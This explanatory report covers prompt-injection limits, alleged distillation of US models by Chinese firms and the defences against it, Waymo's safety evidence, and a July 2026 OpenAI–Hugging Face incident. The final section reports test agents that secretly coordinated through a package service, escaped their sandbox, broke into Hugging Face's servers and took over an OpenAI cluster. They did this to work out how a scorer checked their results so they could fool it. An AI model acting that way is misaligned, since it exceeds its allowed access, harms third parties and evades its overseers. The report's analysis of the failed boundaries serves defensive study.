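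### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection can never be fully prevented the way SQL injection can. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He expects such methods to make attacks rarer and less harmful, but tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop them. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to rely on databases but few had protected them. OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

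Gruss is somewhat more hopeful. He agrees that mixing trusted and untrusted text is a basic design flaw, but he thinks redesigning the models or requiring safeguards in the applications around them could fix it. According to The Decoder's headline about Opus 5, Anthropic may already have solved the problem for browsers.

The test results are consistent with David C's prediction that defences would lower the risk without eliminating it, since Opus 5 still failed 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. But they make his point less important for some uses. Companies employ people who occasionally fall for fraudulent emails, and manage the risk by limiting what each person can do. If a model became harder to fool than a careful employee, it would be odd to reject it only because nobody could prove it was immune.

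The comparison with an employee is imperfect because employees differ from one another, while thousands of companies may use identical copies of a model. An email that works on one copy may work on many others. If the same campaign succeeded against 2% of 10,000 companies, the attacker would get data from 200 of them. A provider therefore has more reason than any single customer to worry about a small failure rate.

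David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The insurer's answer could differ from task to task. It might let Heron summarise a claimant's letter with only that claimant's file open, since a successful attack would reveal little that the claimant didn't already know. Letting Heron search every customer's medical records while it reads mail from strangers would be much harder to justify.

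## Distillation: copying a model through its public service

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher. A competitor could use it to copy some of Heron's abilities into its own model from Heron's ordinary answers, even while Heron's weights stayed on the developer's servers.

### What a copier gains

The copier starts with its own model, called the student, and trains it on answers from the model being copied, called the teacher. For each of thousands or millions of questions, the copier adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more likely. If the training goes well, the student also improves on similar questions that the copier never asked the teacher.

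A useful set of examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They could reuse the answers they had collected without querying o1 again.

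Worked reasoning is more useful to a copier than answers alone, because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. A copier can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude do this using a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student learns from its own attempts as well as the teacher's.

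The copier gets only Heron's answers to the questions it asks, and Heron may refuse some of them. It does not get the weights, the training code or the developer's data. The student has its own starting weights and often a different design, so even if it matches the teacher on the kinds of question the copier collected, it may behave quite differently on others. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the copier still needs advanced computing power. Someone who stole Heron's weights would have all of Heron's abilities at once, including any that its developer had overlooked or had blocked in the public service.

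Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is plausible even though those safeguards also apply to the copier's requests, because a student that has learned to program well can write harmful programs unless its own developer prevents it.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

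Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of similar conduct in a letter to two US senators. According to The Standard, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign between 22 April and 5 June.

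On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a public advisory alleging that six China-based companies had together taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The table compares the agencies' allegations with Anthropic's counts.

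| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Collection of reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
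| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Not in either accusation | Copying of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not in either accusation | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic said in February that it had identified the three companies with high confidence. It relied on technical records of the requests and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check the identifications.

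The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be fully independent of it. It reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, a detail Anthropic had published in February. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

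OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, according to Downing (2026) in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said that people linked to Moonshot had led a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and that it had logged 16,000 such requests from 4,000 accounts. That is far fewer than Anthropic's millions, but more than the whole Shanghai training set. OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, so the link is less certain than the requests themselves.

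The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about Anthropic's letter. But China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength".

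### Permission

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and its accusers agree. Anthropic writes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google offers distillation to its cloud customers but forbids anyone to distil its Gemini models without permission.

Heron's insurer might pay the developer for a small version of Heron that runs on a laptop at the scene of a flood. Nobody would object to that, because the developer has agreed to it. The insurer might also use a few thousand of Heron's answers to train a program that sorts incoming letters. Whether it may do so depends on its contract, but OpenAI and Anthropic mainly restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, and a letter sorter hardly competes with Heron.

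A rival that opened an account in its own name and used the model's answers to build a general assistant would probably break the contract. If it used thousands of false identities, it would also be deceiving the developer about who its customers were. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies objected to this second practice, which combines coordinated extraction with misuse of accounts, but called distillation itself legitimate.

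Breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime, and the law on model outputs is unsettled. Google describes unauthorised distillation as effectively a form of intellectual property theft, whereas the Reuters article says that distillation is not illegal. US officials warned Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 that some distillation could amount to such theft. The regulators said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

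Export controls are also a poor fit because they were written for goods such as chips and don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

China has made a similar accusation against American firms, as AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American developers have also trained their models on a great deal of text without the writers' permission, which makes it harder for them to argue that learning from someone else's output is theft. Their objection to false accounts is stronger because it doesn't depend on that argument.

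### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of copied text gives some support to both. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case produced 1,000 words, the total would be about 38 billion tokens. That is roughly a seventh of what the 13-billion-weight model in the poisoning experiment was trained on, and a far smaller fraction of the many trillions of tokens used to pretrain a leading model. So a copier would still have to do nearly all of its own pretraining. But 38 billion tokens is an enormous amount for the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason,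 write code and use tools. Anthropic says the three companies it named in February were after those abilities.

DeepSeek is the most famous case because in late 2024 it gave the cost of training its V3 model as only $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. They may be right, but SecureWorld notes that they did not offer an independent estimate of the true cost. Most of the models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, from Claude 3.7 to GPT-5, also came out after the original V3 and its successor R1, the models that startled investors. Their answers could have improved DeepSeek's later versions, but only older models on the list, such as variants of GPT-4, could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

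The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is similar, with the agencies alleging that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5 was new in June 2026 and went offline for a time after 12 June, yet people were already using Kimi K3 in July. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so any copying from Fable 5 probably affected only the end of training. Other researchers said in July that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Also in July, ten weeks before OpenAI made its accusation, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied from the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

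Better evidence might come from what happens when copying gets harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to stronger defences at OpenAI and Anthropic. But new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres arrived at about the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is accurate, computing power matters a great deal to Moonshot however much it copies.

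Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent of American technology than it is. Chinese companies want buyers to credit their engineers. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Public evidence suggests that distillation helps substantially in the later stages of training, but the claim that it is the main cause of China's progress is unproven.

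Copied abilities may also be worth less than they first seem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that foreign developers should have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers worried that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

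### Defences, and who pays for them

Most protections for a weights file do nothing to stop distillation. At 1,000 words an answer, the exchanges in the Alibaba case would come to about 170 gigabytes of text. A service like the one imagined earlier, which sends out 300 gigabytes a day, would send about 80 times as much over the same 45 days, so a cap on outgoing data would not catch the copying. Encrypting the weights or locking the building would not help either, because the answers are what the developer sells.

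Copying a model through its public service requires a long series of answers, so a developer that notices halfway through can still withhold the rest. The victim of a file theft lacks this advantage because the thief needs only one successful transfer. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

Identity checks are the nearest equivalent to vetting staff, but a public service has to check millions of strangers rather than people it has chosen to employ. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. This would hardly affect a large insurer with a signed contract, but a student or a two-person company may have to send documents and wait.

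Rate limits, which restrict how much one customer can ask, are cheap to run and easy to explain, but a limit low enough to stop the Alibaba campaign would make the service useless to some of its best customers. Anthropic's figures for the campaign work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, and many programmers would send more than that in a morning.

The developer therefore has to look for accounts that act together, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one honest account in 200 would flag about 22,500 copiers and 50,000 honest customers, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Monitoring access to model weights is far easier, because the company can contact the few employees involved and ask them.

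Giving less detail in answers reduces what a student can learn from each one. Claude's programming interface already encrypts the record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on what developers can change partway through a conversation. The restriction first applied to new accounts on several models, and it covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some honest developers have to rewrite software that used to work or accept errors, unless they let the service discard the affected reasoning. The model may then produce many more tokens, which developers normally pay for. Encryption also prevents an insurer from reading the reasoning to find out why Heron recommended rejecting a claim.

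No single provider sees every attempt at distillation, so companies have begun to share information. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the White House promised in April to share intelligence and help companies coordinate. Lawfare found the government's promised actions underwhelming. Computer security teams commonly share signs of a break-in, but here the shared information is about customers. Because of one mistaken report, an honest company could lose access to several models at once, and it might struggle to find out which provider made the mistake.

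The most contentious measure is the US agencies' September recommendation that providers secretly give suspected copiers worse or altered answers, while telling legitimate researchers about any change. Providers would keep the change secret from copiers because a copier who knew about it could work around it. But, as The Next Web objected, any customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

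Anthropic had already tried something similar when it launched Fable 5, limiting the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling affected users. After an outcry, it apologised in June and made the limits visible, so users now see when a request goes to an older model instead, according to Willison (2026). The company explained that hidden limits could be narrower and produce very few false alarms, and that visible limits take longer to make robust because people can probe them.

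Hidden changes are a particular problem for assurance. Suppose the insurer tests Heron on 2,000 old claims, is satisfied, and the following month sends it 50,000 new ones after a storm. A detector might flag this surge of similar questions as copying. If Heron's developer responded by silently reducing the quality of the answers, the insurer would be relying on test results from a better assistant than the one it was now using, and would have no reason to retest it.

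## Waymo: assurance from operating records

An insurer that doubts its tests of an AI assistant can also look at how the assistant has performed at work. Few AI services have a public record long enough to show how much such evidence can establish, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, does. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in 15 US metropolitan areas. The failures that led to two recalls in November 2026 involved no attacks on its cars, so this case concerns assurance, not security.

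Waymo calls the system that drives its cars the Waymo Driver. In late 2025 the company explained that it trains a large foundation model for driving and distils smaller models from it to run in the cars, which is a permitted form of distillation. The cars also carry several types of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough.

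### The safety case

Waymo prepares a safety case, which is an assurance case about physical harm, before anyone rides with a new version of the Driver. Waymo describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down by hazard, decides what results would be acceptable, and compares the evidence with those criteria before release. The evidence covers the vehicle's design, its driving and how the company runs the service.

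One hypothetical branch of such an argument might claim that the car will stay out of a freeway lane that workers have closed. Engineers would argue that the car can recognise cones and signs, plan a route around them, and leave the lane safely if it enters by mistake. They would support each step with simulations, trials on a private track and test drives with a specialist behind the wheel. They would also record their assumptions, such as that road crews will mark closures in one of the ways the engineers have tested.

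Setting out the argument lets a critic find its weak step. A road worker could object to that last assumption without understanding the software. But people won't collect evidence about a hazard they haven't thought of. The word "unreasonable" also requires a judgment, which Waymo initially makes about its own product.

Some pre-release evidence can be persuasive. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the people involved with the Waymo Driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces other people's behaviour.

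Outside checks have been narrower. An independent auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance programme, whose staff give a car extra information in confusing situations, conformed to the industry's best practices, but the audit did not cover how the cars drive. Waymo also describes its safety case as an independent analysis of its release process, but reviewers who are independent of the software's engineers may still work for the company.

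### The record through June 2026

Waymo uses its crash record to check whether its earlier decisions were right. The record can't replace the safety case, because there is no crash record until after release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company announced that the cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

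Waymo gives the exact reduction in injury crashes as 82.12%. Since that is 841 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance (841 ÷ 0.8212), which leaves 183 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 0.67 crashes per million miles, or one in about 1.5 million miles, against 3.77 per million for human drivers. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
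|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, on the usual assumption that crashes are rare and independent. They don't include any uncertainty in the human rate. The range in the last row is wide because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

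Most of the difficult choices concern the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers start from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. Location makes a large difference, with a resulting human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

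They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A company's crash rate for its own fleet is like each driver's rate, so comparing it with total human crashes per mile would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The last adjustment accounts for injury crashes that people don't report to police. US officials estimate that 32% go unreported, whereas Waymo has to report every one it knows of, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city, but even without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

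Waymo employees do this analysis using methods from peer-reviewed papers, such as the one by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The company publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. A separate study protects better against choices Waymo might make in its own favor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026.

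IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

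The judgment about what a person would report could be wrong. If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the overall reduction would have been only 37%. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain San Francisco's weaker result.

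### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think the human average is too easy to beat because it includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does compare the Driver with an alert human in simulations before release. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, it also compared the Driver with people driving recent car models, which have better safety features, and injury claims were still 90% lower.

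This seems a good answer to whether Waymo has made the streets safer, but a regulator might reasonably expect more of a machine than of an average driver. The whole fleet runs the same software, and regulators can require a company to correct a fault in all its cars, which they cannot do with tired drivers.

Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people in them to hurt, but this can't explain much of the difference in injuries. The injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

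Objections about where the cars drive are harder to answer. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that they travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cities in the comparison also have little snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Waymo acknowledges this. Matching the human benchmark to the same places makes the comparison fair there, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis blizzard.

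A crash count also leaves out problems that don't end in a crash, and would do so even if a patient died because an ambulance was delayed. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, which noted that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report.

### Closed lanes and police signals

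The largest failure of 2026 was of this kind. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been entering construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the cars driving past ramp closure signs. In June, the company filed a recall report that listed more than a dozen such incidents, and it later resumed the rides.

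On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

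California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit, barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrective measures had not stopped them from entering construction zones. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept offering rides on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

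Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars that entered a closed freeway lane and kept driving in it. Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* counted 11 such entries and noted that Waymo's federal filing contained no final remedy. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already installed an update for that fault.

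Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the Route 101 incident, and called the episodes "largely isolated". The average gave no warning because a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the record, which makes the record look very slightly better. Even if one of the cars had injured a worker, adding that crash to the other 183 would have left the reduction at 82%.

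The published comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles there for a statistical comparison. Waymo says it will add them when it has driven more. The company could therefore be right that its cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets, and the department could also have been right to bar them from freeways. The order fits the evidence fairly well, since it restricted the cars only where they had failed.

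The freeway ban could plausibly make people less safe, because some passengers will take freeway trips with human drivers instead, and injury crashes have dropped on city streets. But nobody can show this without a freeway benchmark, and the people most exposed to a car in a closed lane are road workers, who never chose to ride in one. The department has asked Waymo to demonstrate that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More crash-free miles would not satisfy that request unless enough of them involved such hazards.

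### When the evidence goes out of date

A crash record reflects the software that was running and the roads and conditions it ran in. Waymo changes its software repeatedly and combines the miles from all versions, because dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. But the combined record may be weak evidence about the version a passenger is riding with today.

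Suppose Waymo installs a new version across a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly its pace in March 2026. At the old rate, the company would expect 2.7 injury crashes a week. If the new version raised that rate by half, it would expect four. But even at the old rate, over a quarter of weeks would have four or more crashes by chance, so Waymo could learn very little from a single bad week. The fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before Waymo could be 95% confident that the new version was better than human drivers at avoiding such crashes. That would take three and a half weeks, and another update may be ready by then.

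This is why Waymo tests each version before release instead of waiting for crash figures. Simulations can run new software through thousands of old situations in a few hours. They work less well when the world has changed. For example, a construction closure can appear overnight on a road that the cars have driven safely many times, and somebody has to notice it and add it to the simulator before the software can be tested on it.

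Old evidence still has some value, though. Waymo argues that a good record builds confidence in the process that produced it, so people can expect similar results from later versions and in new cities. That is reasonable, since a company that has released many safe versions has probably learned how to test them. By the same reasoning, Waymo's record on freeway construction zones should lower confidence in how its process handles that hazard. Waymo identified the problem in the spring and took corrective measures, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

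A safety case can allow for this by stating what would make its evidence out of date. Entering a new city, allowing freeway driving or changing the sensors could each require the company to review the affected claims, as could any incident that contradicts an assumption, even if nobody is hurt. Counting entries into closed lanes would have given Waymo an earlier signal than counting injuries, because the entries happen more often.

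Heron's insurer could build a similar record by comparing the assistant's mistakes with those of claims staff who handle the same kinds of claim. The assistant's mistakes would be harder to notice than a crash that sets off an airbag, because a customer wrongly refused payment for a burst pipe may accept the answer. The insurer would need people to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody had complained about. It would also have to start collecting evidence again when Heron's developer replaced the model or when the insurer began selling a new kind of policy.

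### A safe car and a stolen model

Waymo's cars, like Heron, need separate evidence of reliability and security. If a thief had copied the company's foundation model from its training cluster in January 2026, the injury rate through June would still be 0.67 per million miles, and IIHS could not learn of the theft from crash reports. The cluster's access logs might reveal the thief, but they would not show how the cars respond to traffic cones.

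Sabotaged training might raise the crash rate by making the cars drive badly, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might never show up in the operating record. A low crash rate is also weak evidence that the cars can handle someone who deliberately places cones to trap them.

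## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in a research environment reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. They were running without the safeguards that surround a product. A developer may feel free to omit those safeguards during testing because a model in a research environment should have no contact with the public.

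### The test

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the model a weakness in a piece of software to exploit, and the model proves success by retrieving a string of data called a flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model will need before release. As is standard, it switches off the classifiers that would block dangerous cyber work in a product.

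The models ran as agents, each in a sandbox without direct internet access. To let them install ordinary software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internally hosted package service, which could fetch files from the internet.

A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model" and clarified a week later that it had never been intended for the public. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers but was running with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model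 and 5% to Sol.

Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and OpenAI found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to turn to forbidden methods.

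### From a missing file to another company's servers

The behaviour began two months earlier, in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams saw some of this in late May.

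| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team observed both in late May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the package service, then overloaded it | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 to 7 July | | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
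| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
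| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI connected the two investigations, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. According to METR, they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the July message board. From reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag as well, and they hoped Hugging Face's private data would reveal how it worked. Without that check, they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

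The agents ran commands on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the company's messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but nobody merged the change. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had checked that the software it distributes was clean.

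Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reported 17,600 actions, most of which failed, though together they gave the attacker access.

The agents also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post, and they entered accounts on several services with passwords or keys left exposed online. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

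Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards for public use blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The attacking models had been running without those safeguards. The staff instead analysed the log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

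OpenAI's alert did not come until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI. Agents running on another unreleased model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain control of the package service. They then read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI doesn't report that they took any model's weights, but administrator control of a research cluster is the kind of access that developers try hardest to deny to spies. OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, a detail that Willison (2026) singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

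### The boundaries that failed

OpenAI had relied on keeping the agents separate, but many of them shared one credential for the package service, and they could leave each other notes without exploiting a security flaw. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main July message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. An agent that found a way through a barrier could tell the others, so the barriers had to withstand the best attempt by any of them.

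Agents also got from a sandbox to the machine running it, and from the research network to the internet. In both May and July, they reached the internet through services that OpenAI had provided for legitimate work. A sandbox's isolation depends on the services it can reach, and this one could reach a complicated program with outside connections and previously unknown flaws. At Hugging Face, the agents then crossed the boundary between user-uploaded data and the servers that process it.

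OpenAI's staff had chances to intervene before the incident reached Hugging Face. The responders on 27 June traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. They fixed the flaw that the agents had used in June, which would have been sensible if the problem had been one faulty program, but the agents found other flaws. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

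### The safeguards that OpenAI kept for customers

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards around its products would have made a difference. Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the models' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe. Auto-review, a safeguard that uses a second model to check an agent's riskier actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI examined. OpenAI also found that giving a model the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99%. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI went further and said it believed that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident.

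The classifier result is unsurprising. ExploitGym tasks require attacking software, so a working classifier should flag both honest and dishonest attempts, and leaving it on would have ruined the measurement. The other two results are more useful because they concern actions outside the task.

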